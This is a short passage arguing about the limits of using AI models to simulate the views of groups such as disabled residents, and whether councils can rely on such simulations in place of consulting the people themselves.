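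A model also lacks the lived experience of the people it simulates. When a blind woman describes how strangers treat her, her account is evidence because she experienced that treatment. If a model produces the same sentences, its account is credible only to the extent that evidence shows it matches hers.

Ordinary polls also leave almost everyone out, since a thousand respondents stand in for millions, but each respondent chose to take part. The objection that simulation excludes people is also weaker when nobody would otherwise have consulted the group. An accurate simulation gives disabled residents more influence if it leads a council to hold a hearing with them, but less if the council uses it to justify cancelling one.

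The council also could not assume that the simulation had stayed accurate. People's views change with events, and the council would have to ask them again to find out whether the model still matched their views.
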